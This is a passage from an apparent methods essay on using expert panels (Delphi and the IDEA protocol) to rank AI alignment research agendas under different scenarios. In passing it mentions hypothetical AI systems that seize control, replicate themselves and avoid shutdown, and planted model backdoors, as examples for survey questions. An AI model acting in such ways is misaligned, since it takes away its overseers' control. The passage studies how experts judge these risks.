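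(0.5 × 0.45) ÷ (0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.9

If a panellist rates interpretability 8 for descendants of today's models and 3 for something new, its overall rating is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 3 = 7.5. But if they suppose that a vast government programme speeds up both kinds of AI equally, they have no reason to change their 0.5 probability that the AI will descend from today's models, and the rating is 5.5. Two people with identical beliefs could therefore differ by two points because they understood the word "assume" differently.

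When a scenario specifies a date or a kind of AI, the funder usually wants the first sort of answer. They want to prepare for the worlds in which a short timeline happens, including whatever else tends to be true of those worlds, and they won't be causing the timeline themselves. Weighting scenarios by their probability also makes sense only for this sort of answer. Supposing is better for conditions that the funder or someone they advise might bring about. In the energy studies, for example, governments choose the funding level. An expert who imagined learning that funding had risen tenfold, rather than supposing it, might infer that the technology had already had a breakthrough.

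Panelists could interpret a scenario about political will in two ways. If they imagine learning that governments will halt AI development in 2029, they may infer that a frightening accident comes first, but they need not infer this if they just suppose that diplomats negotiate a halt.

The wording can make the choice plain, as in this invented scenario:

> You learn today, from a source you trust completely, that by the end of 2030 an AI company will have systems that can do all of its research without human help. Nobody else knows this. The systems will descend from today's language models. Three American companies will be within six months of each other. Governments will require safety tests but will not stop anyone from training a model. The pace of AI progress will stay at about twice that of 2025, and AI will let each alignment researcher do as much as three could without it. The danger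 to consider is a misaligned system that seizes control from people. We have left open how hard alignment is and whether models' written reasoning stays readable.

The second sentence matters because a panellist might otherwise imagine companies and other funders already reacting to the news.

### Panellists who find a scenario incredible

Some panellists will think a scenario like this absurd, and the organisers should usually ask them to answer anyway. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. A panel that met in January 2026 and refused to consider a doubling by October would have had nothing useful to say about the year that followed.

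A panellist's answer about a scenario they find incredible may not be meaningful, because accepting the scenario would mean giving up some other belief, and there may be several candidates. It helps to ask which of their beliefs would have turned out wrong. They might reply, for example, that AI must need far less real-world experimentation than they thought, which gives others an interpretation of the scenario to examine. If they can't think of any way for the scenario to come true, it is better to leave the answer blank than to guess.

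Sceptics may also imagine a milder version of a scenario without saying so. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that people's expectations about AI may have affected how they interpreted the conditions. If the condition is that an AI has resisted being shut down, a worried person might imagine one that defies powerful governments, while a sceptic imagines a case that only technically counts. A threat model should therefore specify how severe the harm is. It may also need to specify what sort of AI causes the harm, since concerns about existential risk often centre on a power-seeking agent, as Bareis, Ackerl and Heil describe in their review of the tacit assumptions behind such futures. A panellist who doubts that AI will act as one agent could read "seizing control" as a gradual handover to many systems.

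Organisers should avoid dropping panellists just because they think a scenario is unlikely. In a short-timeline scenario, that would leave mostly people who expect short timelines, and they may share other opinions too. It's safer to calculate the ranking with and without panellists who give the scenario less than, say, a 5% chance.

### Separating the reading from the value of the research

If a few readings of a scenario cover all the possibilities without overlapping, a panellist's rating of an agenda breaks down as follows:

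value of the agenda in scenario S = sum over readings *m* of P(*m* given S) × V(*m*)

Here P(*m* given S) is the panellist's probability for a reading if the scenario holds, and V(*m*) is how much good the agenda would do under that reading. (This assumes that the reading captures everything about the scenario that affects the agenda's value. If it doesn't, the panel needs finer readings.)

Take the one-line scenario again, which leaves the kind of AI open. Three invented panellists rate interpretability:

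| Panellist | Probability that AI descends from today's models | Value if it does | Value if it is something new | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 8 | 3 | 7.5 |
| B | 0.3 | 8 | 3 | 4.5 |
| C | 0.9 | 5 | 0 | 4.5 |

B and C give the same rating, so a facilitator who saw only the last column would probably ask A to explain the high one. But A and B differ only about the future, as Ana and Ben did in the earlier example, while A and C differ only about interpretability. B and C differ about both, so an argument that persuaded B to raise the rating might not persuade C.

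The hidden disagreement can also decide the ranking. Suppose all three experts rate scalable oversight 6 under either reading. In the scenario as written, B and C rate oversight above interpretability, so oversight wins two to one. If the organisers add that AI descends from today's models, B's rating of interpretability rises to 8 and interpretability wins two to one.

Collecting every number in the table is a lot of work, because two readings per scenario turn the 40 ratings for ten agendas and four scenarios into 80, and add four probabilities. It takes less work to ask everyone for the four probabilities, and to ask for separate ratings under each reading only where an agenda's ratings are widely spread.

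The pooled energy studies show how hard it is to interpret a spread without such information. They covered nuclear power, solar power, carbon capture, biofuels and electricity from biomass, and drew on 114 experts between 2009 and 2011. The experts estimated future costs under low, medium or high government funding, but the teams defined these levels differently. "High" funding for solar was about $340 million a year in the European study and $4.1 billion in Harvard's. Only the third team, at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, specified that a larger budget would pay for the same projects plus some extra ones. Diaz Anadon and colleagues acknowledge that the other two teams' experts may have been thinking about different projects at each level.

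For the European and Harvard studies, Diaz Anadon and colleagues split the variance of the pooled estimates into uncertainty within each expert's own forecast and disagreement between experts. Disagreement made up more than half of the variance in 21 of the 27 combinations of study, technology and funding level. For solar power with high funding, it made up 17% in the European study but about 80% in the Harvard study. They suggest that individual experts may be overconfident, or that knowledge of the technologies has not spread widely. Some of the disagreement might also come from experts reading the funding condition differently, but how much can't be determined from the variance.

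The teams' rankings disagreed too. When the five technologies were ranked by how much extra funding would cut their costs, each came first or second in at least one team's results. Biofuels did well in the European study and poorly in both American ones, possibly because the American experts knew that the US government and BP were already investing heavily, and so expected less from additional money. If so, the disagreement came mostly from what the experts assumed about existing investment, not from their views of biofuels.

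Diaz Anadon and colleagues concluded that it was too early to pick winners and that a broad portfolio might be best. The version they published in 2016, *Expert Views — and Disagreements — About the Potential of Energy Technology R&D*, also urges caution about which technologies would benefit most. Spreading the money is sensible if experts disagree about the research itself. But if they mostly disagree about what the scenario means, a funder may do better by finding out which reading is correct, or by choosing a different agenda for each reading.

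### Why the panel should not vote on the reading

If the panel votes on what the scenario means and then rates the agendas under the winning reading, it can end up endorsing something that most of its members reject. Suppose three panellists agree that interpretability belongs in the top three if and only if both AI descends from today's models and interpretability tools will be ready in time.

| Panellist | Descends from today's models? | Tools ready in time? | Top three? |
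|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's votes are inconsistent even though each panellist's are consistent. Interpretability makes the top three if the panel votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion from them, but not if it votes on the conclusion directly.

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. In one of their examples, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They think it worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the device effective and the loss bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these premises, so every premise has majority support, but all three workers oppose the sacrifice. List and Pettit prove that no procedure, majority voting or otherwise, can always produce a consistent set of group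 judgments if it has to accept every combination of consistent individual views, count everyone equally and apply the same rule to every proposition.

Majority voting can still give a panel consistent conclusions. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) shows that it does so if the members can stand in a line so that, for each proposition, everyone who accepts it is on one side and everyone who rejects it is on the other. Alignment researchers might line up like this if their expected timelines determined all their other answers, but that seems unlikely.

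A panel can legitimately vote on how to read a scenario, but the vote changes the question. The resulting ranking applies to the scenario plus the winning reading, and the organisers have to label it that way, not present it as the panel's opinion of the original scenario.

List and Pettit's theorem concerns yes-or-no judgments, and the conflict is milder with numbers. For A, B and C above, averaging their overall values gives 5.5. Averaging their probabilities and values first, and then applying the formula, also gives 5.5, but only because each of them sees a five-point gap between the readings. If C's values were 10 and 0, the two methods would give 7.0 and 6.7. Calculating each panellist's overall value before averaging avoids the problem, because the result combines conclusions that people hold.

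### What long discussion can settle

Perhaps panellists could instead talk until they agree on a reading. The closest test is an adversarial collaboration that Rosenberg and colleagues ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. In such a project, people who disagree work together to find out why. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent a median of 80 hours on it, and the worried participants spent a median of 31. Both groups argued on a forum, summarised each other's views in one-to-one video calls and looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds about the danger.

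Neither side changed its forecast much. The sceptics' median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of that fall was unrelated to the discussion, since three of the six people who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to how policymakers and the public had responded to recent events in AI.

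But the project did clarify some of the disagreement. Each side could summarise the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main cause. The groups were also much closer about the next thousand years, with median probabilities of 40% (worried) and 30% (sceptics) for a set of very bad outcomes from AI. They differed mainly on how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Any of these could be a variable in a scenario.

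One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find, by 2030, that AI could replicate itself and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would, in expectation, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. The change is small partly because someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't coherently expect more than a 10% chance of seeing evidence that raises it to 1%, since 10% of 1% is 0.1%.

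Rosenberg and colleagues asked about one condition at a time, while a scenario fixes several, so scenarios might do more to bring people together than this result suggests. Their participants were also estimating the chance of catastrophe, and two people who disagree about that might still agree on which research would help most in a given world. A scenario-by-scenario panel would test both possibilities better.

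Scientists who have taken part in adversarial collaborations report similarly mixed results. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% said that nobody had, and 41% gave more complicated answers, such as that they now knew when each side's intuition held. Organisers also can't simply adopt the more reliable side's reading. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts were similarly accurate overall on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. Discussion is worth the time mainly because it shows the panel how its members read a scenario, and the panel can then keep more than one reading.

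### From first draft to final scenarios

Before recruiting the full panel, the organisers should try each scenario on five or six people with different views of AI. Each participant reads the text aloud, describes the world they imagine, and rates a few agendas while explaining why. The organisers then ask about anything the participant didn't mention, such as who built the AI or what governments were doing. If two participants made different assumptions, the organisers ask each whether they would change their ratings under the other's assumptions. If neither would, the text can stay as it is.

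The differences that do matter become a short list of readings, with "something else" at the end. During the real exercise, panellists give each reading a probability before they rate any agendas, so that they can't adjust the reading to justify a rating. The question has to ask for probabilities explicitly. In a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, a post about the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts, a reader objected that the institute had reported probabilities for scenarios although it had asked respondents about the "best matching" one. The institute changed the wording of its report.

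If the first answers show substantial support for each of two readings, say at least 20% on average, and the two readings put different agendas near the top, the organisers should split the scenario in two. Each split gives panellists another full scenario to answer, so a busy panel will have time for only one or two. For other disagreements, the organisers can keep the scenario whole and publish the disagreement beside the ranking. Here is an invented example: "Of 40 panellists, 26 thought it more likely than not that AI would descend from today's models, and they ranked interpretability first. The other 14 ranked it fifth."

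## Running the panel as a Delphi

Delphi grew out of cold-war research at the American RAND Corporation. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-type atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. The first anonymous answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After further questionnaires they ranged from 167 to 360, which reduced the ratio of highest to lowest from 100 to about 2.

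Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, wrote that Delphi aims for the most reliable consensus a group of experts can reach. Their panel estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut US munitions output by a given amount, and nobody could check whether its consensus was right. An alignment panel is in much the same position, because most of its scenarios will never happen, so nobody will find out which agenda would have helped most in them.

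### Three rounds of ratings

*Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) describes the classical Delphi, which begins with an open-ended questionnaire. Panellists name the issues that matter, and the organisers turn these into questions for the next round. An alignment panel that already has its agendas and scenarios can start with ratings, as most Delphi panels do.

In round one, a panellist reads a scenario, gives a probability for each interpretation of it, and rates from 0 to 10 every agenda they understand. They then write a few sentences explaining their highest rating and a few explaining their lowest before going on to the next scenario. With 50 panellists and four scenarios, that makes 400 rationales. Asking for a rationale for each of ten agendas would make 2,000, which is too many to read.

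The organisers then remove the names from the rationales and sort them by scenario and agenda. They should separate reasons about how to read the scenario, such as "AI won't descend from today's models", from reasons about the research, such as "these tools fail on large models". The first kind should change panellists' probabilities, and the second kind should change their ratings.

In round two, each panellist sees their own earlier answers beside the group's answers and reasons. They can revise anything, and can reply to a reason they think is wrong. Round three repeats this with the new ratings and replies. Panellists should finish all the agendas in one scenario before they see the feedback for another, so that an argument about a short timeline doesn't affect the ratings for a long one.

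Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, justified anonymity by observing that the person who talks most has a lot of influence over a discussion, though how much people talk has little to do with how much they know. Alignment is also a small field, where panellists may review each other's papers or apply to each other for jobs, so a junior researcher might not want to publicly rank a prospective employer's agenda last.

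Keeping panellists anonymous is hard in a small field, though. A rationale that begins "as we showed last year" identifies its writer, so the organisers have to edit such phrases out. They also need a private code for each panellist, to link that person's answers between rounds.

Anonymity can deprive panellists of useful information. Rowe and Wright point out that members of a real group may know their colleagues' strengths and weaknesses, and can use that knowledge when deciding whom to believe. The organisers could restore some of this information by marking whether the writer of a rationale works on the agenda, as long as several panellists do, so that the mark doesn't identify the writer.

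### What to show between rounds

An average alone can mislead. Suppose ten panellists rate interpretability 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 8, 8, 9, 9 and 9 in a short-timeline scenario. The mean is 5.6 and the median 5.5, but nobody gave a rating between 4 and 7. A panellist who saw only the average would conclude that the group thought interpretability moderately useful. A histogram shows two camps, and the organisers can then check whether the camps read the scenario differently.

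Early Delphis asked only respondents with unusual answers to explain themselves. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a procedure with four questionnaires in which anyone outside the middle half of the answers had to defend their estimate or reconsider it. This puts the burden of proof on the minority and makes it slightly less work to agree with everyone else. Rowe and Wright tentatively recommend collecting reasons from the whole panel, partly because people who gave the same number may have reached it in different ways.

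The evidence is mixed on whether showing panellists each other's reasons improves accuracy. In one of Dalkey's experiments, people whose estimates fell outside the middle half explained them, and the group saw a summary of the explanations. The group became no more accurate than a control group that saw only the statistics. But in an experiment Rowe and Wright published in 1996, accuracy improved most among panellists who saw reasons without averages. They changed their forecasts less than people who saw only averages or who simply answered again, but their changes tended to be in the right direction.

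The kind of question may explain the difference. Dalkey asked questions that an almanac could answer, and he noted that the feedback contained only more opinions and no hard information. Explaining a guess about the number of telephones in Africa may teach others little. A rationale about an alignment agenda can include evidence that others can check, such as an experiment that failed on a larger model. The form should therefore ask for the most important piece of evidence as well as the argument.

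The organisers can also give equal space to the best reasons for a high rating and for a low one, however many people are on each side. Dalkey suggested telling each person only where their answer stood in the group's distribution, so that they would have no median to aim for. Or the organisers can show the reasons first, collect revised ratings, and only then show the histogram.

### The evidence that Delphi improves judgment

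Dalkey's experiments at RAND in 1968 used university students and about 300 factual questions. Typically, a group answered 20 questions, saw the median and the middle half of its answers, and answered again. Across 220 tabulated questions, the group's median moved closer to the truth on 89, moved further away on 51 and stayed equally accurate on 80. When accuracy changed, it improved 64% of the time, though typically by a small amount.

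Answering a second time doesn't seem to explain the improvement. When one group answered 20 questions again without any feedback, its median improved on nine and got worse on nine. A second group's median improved on four and got worse on seven. Both groups later saw feedback, and the second group's median then improved on nine questions and got worse on five. However, Rowe and Wright cite two later studies in which groups that got feedback did no better than groups that just answered again, or did worse.

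Dalkey also compared Delphi with discussion. Two groups of five graduate students answered 20 questions, with each group answering half by questionnaire and half by talking until they agreed. The questionnaire answers were more accurate on 13 questions and the discussion answers on seven, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The result was clearer in a separate study by Robert Campbell, where Delphi groups made the better forecast for 13 of 16 economic indicators and groups that worked however they liked did so for two.

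Rowe and Wright later gathered the published comparisons. Delphi beat the plain average of individuals' answers in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. Only five of the 12 found a significant improvement, though, and two of those five may have used the same data. The other seven gave Delphi qualified support, such as an advantage only for some kinds of question. In one of the two studies where Delphi lost, the panel's answers got worse between rounds on seven of eight items.

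Delphi did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), an earlier review by the same authors, also counts two ties, while the 2001 chapter counts one in its abstract and two in its main text. The 1999 review also found no consistent advantage over other structured group methods, so much of the benefit may come from having some structure rather than from Delphi's particular rules.

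Delphi had strong critics inside RAND too. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and that better questionnaire methods should replace it except perhaps for informal exploration. Most of the later studies do find some improvement, which answers part of this criticism. But they mostly tested students on artificial questions and gave them little feedback beyond averages. Rowe and Wright argue that this is a weak version of Delphi to judge the method by. A full Delphi with real experts might do better than the experiments suggest, but few studies have checked.

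Two of the reviewed studies help decide who should re-rate what. In one, staff of a computing company and naval personnel became more accurate over the rounds on questions in their own fields and less accurate on others. That supports letting panellists leave unfamiliar agendas blank in every round. In the other, all the panellists had the same information, and Delphi did no better than averaging. Alignment researchers who read the same papers and forums might gain little from each other's rationales, so it is worth recruiting some who read other sources.

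### Moving towards the majority

People may change their answers because others disagree with them, whether or not the others are right. Dalkey's data give this worry considerable support. The further someone's first answer was from the median, the more they changed it. Distance from the true answer had a similar but much weaker effect. After the second round, the answers were much closer together but only slightly more accurate, and Dalkey concluded that the groups had converged too much. A narrow spread in the last round of a Delphi is therefore poor evidence that the panel knows the answer.

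Panellists who move toward the group's mean can still make it more accurate if those who don't move know more. Suppose the right rating for an agenda is 8. Three well-informed panellists say 8 and the other seven say 4, so the mean is 5.2. The three keep their rating, and the seven each move halfway to the mean, to 4.6. The new mean is 5.62, which is closer to the right rating even though nobody learned anything about the agenda.

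Dalkey found that people who kept their answers had been more accurate to begin with, and so did Rowe and Wright in 1996. But if the right rating in the example is 4 and the three are just stubborn, the group moves away from the truth by the same arithmetic. People may hold out because they are confident. Rowe and Wright cite one study in which confident panellists changed less, though their own experiment didn't find this. In alignment, someone may also hold out because they have spent years on an agenda or need money for it. The organisers should check whether the people who didn't move were the ones who work on the agenda, and whether the rest of the panel moved towards them.

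That check still can't show who was right. Dalkey faced a similar problem with value judgments, which may have no true answer, and proposed three signs that a group's judgments have some substance. Individual answers shouldn't be arbitrary, the group should converge after seeing feedback, and two similar groups should reach similar answers and move in the same direction. Convergence is the weakest sign, since pressure to conform would also produce it.

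Comparing two groups is a much better test for herding, and it is easy to do with a large panel. The organisers split the panel at random and show each half only its own feedback. Suppose evaluations and scalable oversight start almost level in both halves. By round three, one half rates evaluations 7.0 and oversight 5.5, while the other rates them 5.4 and 6.9. Each half seems to have reached a conclusion, but that conclusion depended on which panellists were in it. If both halves end with the same agenda ahead, herding within a half becomes a less likely explanation, although both could still share a mistake.

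### The 2026 Delphi study of AI risks

The closest large precedent for an alignment panel is Noetel's study of AI risks. Its 272 experts came from 37 countries and qualified through at least two years in a relevant job or at least three substantial research contributions. The team found them through direct invitations, referrals, professional networks and an open nomination form. Of the 826 people invited directly or through referrals, 163 (20%) completed the survey. The study's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, lists staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes among the participants, along with risk managers from banks and other large companies. Only nine of the experts worked at frontier AI companies, which would be too few for a panel on alignment research.

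The panel considered 24 risks, from discrimination to AI systems that pursue their own goals, over the five years to 2030. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for a lack of transparency in AI systems. They also judged which groups and industries were most vulnerable to each risk, and who was responsible for dealing with it.

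The experts considered two scenarios, each described in one sentence. In "Business as Usual", organisations and governments "continue their existing practices but do not implement additional AI-specific risk mitigations". In "Pragmatic Mitigations", they "make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI". The experts expected every risk to cause less severe harm in the second scenario.

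The team kept the wording short because they thought a specific figure, such as a percentage of GDP spent on safety, might anchor people to a number when even experts wouldn't know what it meant in practice. A detailed policy package would have included assumptions that some experts rejected, and no description would have left the answers impossible to interpret. Six people who tried the survey while thinking aloud took "pragmatic mitigations" to mean realistic measures for the near term. The team acknowledges that panellists may still have imagined different policies.

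This was a defensible choice for comparing risks, but it would work less well for research agendas, because their ranking can depend on which measures governments and companies adopt.

For each risk and scenario, an expert spread 100 points over five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Someone who gives the levels 10, 20, 30, 20 and 20 points thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe. If the levels count as 1 to 5, their average severity is 3.2. Unlike a single rating, the points show whether an expert is sure of a middling outcome or expects either very little harm or a disaster. Each answer takes five numbers, though, so an alignment panel might use this method only for the few agendas near the top.

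The average severity can be misleading because the levels represent very unequal amounts of harm. "Substantial" harm included up to 99 deaths, while "catastrophic" harm meant more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A risk with a 25% chance of catastrophe and a 75% chance of negligible harm averages 2.0. A risk that is certain to do substantial harm averages 3.0 and ranks higher, although most people would worry more about the first risk.

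In the business-as-usual scenario, the five highest averages were almost equal:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

A gap of 0.05 points between first and fifth is too small to support an order, particularly when different people rated different risks. Power centralisation would rank above competitive dynamics if these five were ordered by probability of catastrophe, but the 95% intervals for that measure also overlap heavily.

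All the experts were also asked to pick the three risks that concerned them most, including risks outside their expertise. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Overreliance on AI came eighth, although it was 20th by severity. Competitive dynamics and false information were among the five most severe risks but not among the five that experts picked most often.

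Noetel's team suggests that experts may have picked vivid risks outside their own fields, or cared about things the severity scale didn't capture. Different people also answered the two questions, so the study can't separate these explanations. An alignment panel could separate them by comparing each person's three picks with their own ratings, using only the agendas they rated.

The first round took place in September 2025, the second in October and the third in November. Between rounds, the experts saw histograms and anonymous comments with a summary above them. The later questionnaires came with each expert's previous answers already filled in. This saves a lot of work on a long survey, but an unchanged answer might mean either that the expert reconsidered it and kept it or that they never looked at it. A tick box labelled "I have read the reasons and am keeping this rating" would distinguish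 the two.

### When to stop

Consensus means that panellists agree with each other, while stability means that they have stopped changing their answers. A panel can have either without the other. If 20 people rate an agenda around 8, another 20 rate it around 3, and hardly anyone moves in the next round, the ratings are stable but there is no consensus. If nearly everyone is within a point of 6 but the median was 4 a round earlier, the panel has reached consensus, but it may not last.

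Noetel's team measured consensus on the five-point questions about vulnerability and responsibility. The main text requires at least 90% of answers to be within one point of the median and more than 60% to be on the median. The supplement gives the second figure as more than 50%. If, for example, 46 of 50 panellists (92%) were within one point of the median and 28 (56%) were on it, they would have reached consensus by the supplement's rule but not by the main text's.

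The rule also makes consensus easier to reach on extreme answers than on middling ones. When the median is 5, the top of the scale, more than half of the panel must have answered 5, so the supplement's second condition is always met. When the median is 3, most of the answers could be 2s and 4s. This may partly explain why 81% of the "extremely vulnerable" judgments reached consensus, compared with only 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" ones. The team didn't apply a consensus rule to the severity ratings, because a yes-or-no threshold doesn't suit answers spread over several levels.

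For rankings of agendas within scenarios, stability is a better reason to stop than consensus. A funder needs to know about a lasting disagreement, and extra rounds might only wear the minority down. Rowe and Wright warn against adding rounds to force a consensus when panellists have good grounds for their different answers. Consensus is still worth reporting, and statistics such as Kendall's *W* measure how well whole rankings agree.

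The organisers should set the stopping rule before round one. They might stop work on a scenario once fewer than 10% of individual ratings have moved by two points or more since the previous round, and no agenda's median has moved by more than half a point. They need both conditions because individual ratings can move in opposite directions and leave the median unchanged. A scenario that settles after round two can drop out of round three, which leaves panellists more time for the others.

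Three rounds should usually be the limit. Rowe and Wright cite one study in which accuracy rose until the third round and then fell, and another in which it improved up to the fourth. They recommend three rounds on this limited evidence, partly because panelists drop out after every round.

In Noetel's study, 214 of the 272 experts (79%) completed all three rounds. The paper lists more than 180 authors besides its core team of five. Many of them were panellists, and the prospect of authorship may have helped to keep them in the study. The paper names these panellists, but their individual answers are not public.

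A panel's opinion can appear to change when panellists drop out between rounds, even if nobody changes an answer. Suppose seven panellists rate an agenda 7 and three rate it 3, for a mean of 5.8. If two of the three leave, the mean rises to 6.5 and the spread shrinks. The stopping rule should therefore use only the ratings of people who took part in both rounds. The organisers should also check whether those who left had rated the agendas differently in round one.

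### Language models as summarisers and panellists

Even 400 rationales are a lot to read. Noetel's team used language models to help summarise the experts' comments, and reviewed the results. The supplement shows one summary, on the risk of AI systems pursuing their own goals. It is labelled as AI-generated, and the 12 original comments are available below it. The summary mostly covers the views of worried experts, but it also includes the minority view that AI has no real goals of its own.

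A summary can still distort a discussion even if every statement in it is true. It may give one person's long comment as much weight as a point that ten people made briefly, or leave out an unusual argument because only one person made it. Readers can also mistake the summary for a participant's comment. One expert in the study responded to what they took to be two colleagues' comments, but one of these, which began "Experts raise fundamental questions about how to judge harm", sounds much more like a line from a summary.

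Organisers can guard against most of this. The model can attach the code numbers of the supporting rationales to each point, so anyone can count them and read the originals. For a sample of agendas, two people who haven't seen the summary can list the arguments in the raw comments and then check that each one appears in the summary. Arguments for minority views are the most likely to be missing, so the organisers should check those first.

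Letting a model answer as a panellist is a bigger step, which Noetel's team did not take. Models are cheap and don't get tired, and they would answer all 40 questions in every round. But asking the same model 50 times doesn't give 50 independent opinions. If the errors in *n* answers are equally large and every pair has correlation *r*, averaging them is only as good as averaging this many independent answers:

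*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Fifty answers from one model, if their errors have a correlation of 0.8, are equivalent to about 1.2 independent answers. Ten people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 3.6. Both correlations are invented, but answers from one model are likely to share many of their mistakes. Using models from several companies would help somewhat, though they are trained on much of the same text. Asking a model to rank research on how to control models also creates a conflict of interest.

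The organisers could test a model alongside the real panel by giving it the same scenarios and agendas before publishing the results, then comparing its ratings with the panel's first-round medians. The standard would be how closely two random halves of the panel agree, since a model can't reasonably be expected to match people better than they match each other. The comparison should cover differences between scenarios as well as overall averages. A model that always puts interpretability near the top might match the average ratings well but fail to reproduce the panel's shift from ranking it first for a long timeline to fifth for a short one.

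Until a model passes such a test, its ratings should stay out of the histogram, where they could sway people, and out of the final calculation. Panellists may consult a chatbot in private, but the form should include a question about whether they did, because ten rationales that make the same point might all come from one model.

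## Running the panel with the IDEA protocol

Delphi panellists read each other's reasons but never talk. In IDEA, panellists make private estimates, discuss them, and then make private estimates again, so anyone puzzled by another panellist's number can ask about it. The protocol grew out of the Australian government's requests for help with biosecurity decisions, and ecologists quickly adopted it. Hemming's *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation* lists koala research priorities in New South Wales among its applications, probably the closest one to ranking research agendas.

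### From recruitment to the pooled estimate

*A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues) advises organisers to recruit 10 to 20 people who differ in age, background and specialism. They mainly need to understand the questions, because status, publications and colleagues' recommendations are poor guides to who will judge well. An alignment panel could therefore include a security engineer or a professional forecaster who has read up on the agendas.

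After an introductory meeting, panellists investigate alone for about two weeks. They can use any source and talk to anyone except each other. Hemming and colleagues prefer to hold back background data until after the first estimates, since people tend to stay close to any number they have seen. Alignment panellists need the scenario text from the start, but other people's forecasts about the agendas can be held back until the first estimates are in.

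Each panellist then submits private estimates under a code name. An analyst checks them for slips, such as a proportion in a box meant for a percentage, and sends everyone a graph of the results. In the discussion, a facilitator picks out contrasting answers and asks what would have to happen for the true value to be that high or that low. This is also a good time to check whether panellists interpret the scenario differently. If the question is ambiguous, the organisers reword it. Everyone then makes a second private estimate, and the analyst pools these, leaving out anyone who dropped out after the first round.

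A discussion can change the result a great deal even if few people change their answers. One group estimated how many crown-of-thorns starfish a survey would find per two-minute tow at a site on the Great Barrier Reef. All but one of the group said 0.5 or less, but the exception was so high that the average came to 10.16. After the discussion three people revised their estimates and the average fell to 0.32. The survey found 0.14. (A median would also have dealt with the outlier, but without giving that person a chance to explain or correct it.)

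The guide allows two weeks to four months for preparation, then two to six weeks for a single group to answer up to 20 or 30 questions.

### Asking for an interval

When the answer is a quantity, panellists respond to four questions. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, give them in this order:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
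3. What is your best estimate?
4. How confident are you that the true value will fall between your lowest and highest values?

Starting with the extremes makes people think about why the value might be low or high before they settle on a best estimate. People are also less overconfident when they choose their own confidence level than when the organisers ask for, say, a 90% interval.

The drawback is that one panellist's interval might carry 60% confidence and another's 90%, so a graph of the raw answers would be misleading. The analyst therefore rescales them all to the same level:

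new lowest = *B* − (*B* − *L*) × *S*/*C*

new highest = *B* + (*U* − *B*) × *S*/*C*

Here *B* is the best estimate, *L* the lowest value, *U* the highest, *C* the panellist's confidence and *S* the common level.

Suppose panellists estimate what percentage of planted backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) a detection tool will find in two years' time. One panellist gives a lowest value of 20%, a highest value of 70% and a best estimate of 40%, with 60% confidence in the range. Rescaling the range to a common confidence level of 80% gives a new lowest value of 40 − 20 × 80/60 = 13.3% and a new highest value of 40 + 30 × 80/60 = 80%. If the original highest value had been 90%, the formula would have given 106.7%, and the analyst would have cut it to 100%.

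The formula is a rough approximation. It widens this interval by a third, but an interval from a bell-shaped distribution would have to widen by about half to go from 60% to 80% confidence. Panellists see the rescaled interval before the second round and can change it if it doesn't match their beliefs.

When experts estimate the probability of a single event, they give only three numbers: the lowest plausible probability, the highest and their best estimate. A range around such a probability is hard to interpret. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, still recommend asking for the bounds, because they may help experts think of reasons against their first guess. They recommend using only the best estimate in calculations, and add that nobody has properly tested whether the bounds help.

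### How IDEA has done in tests

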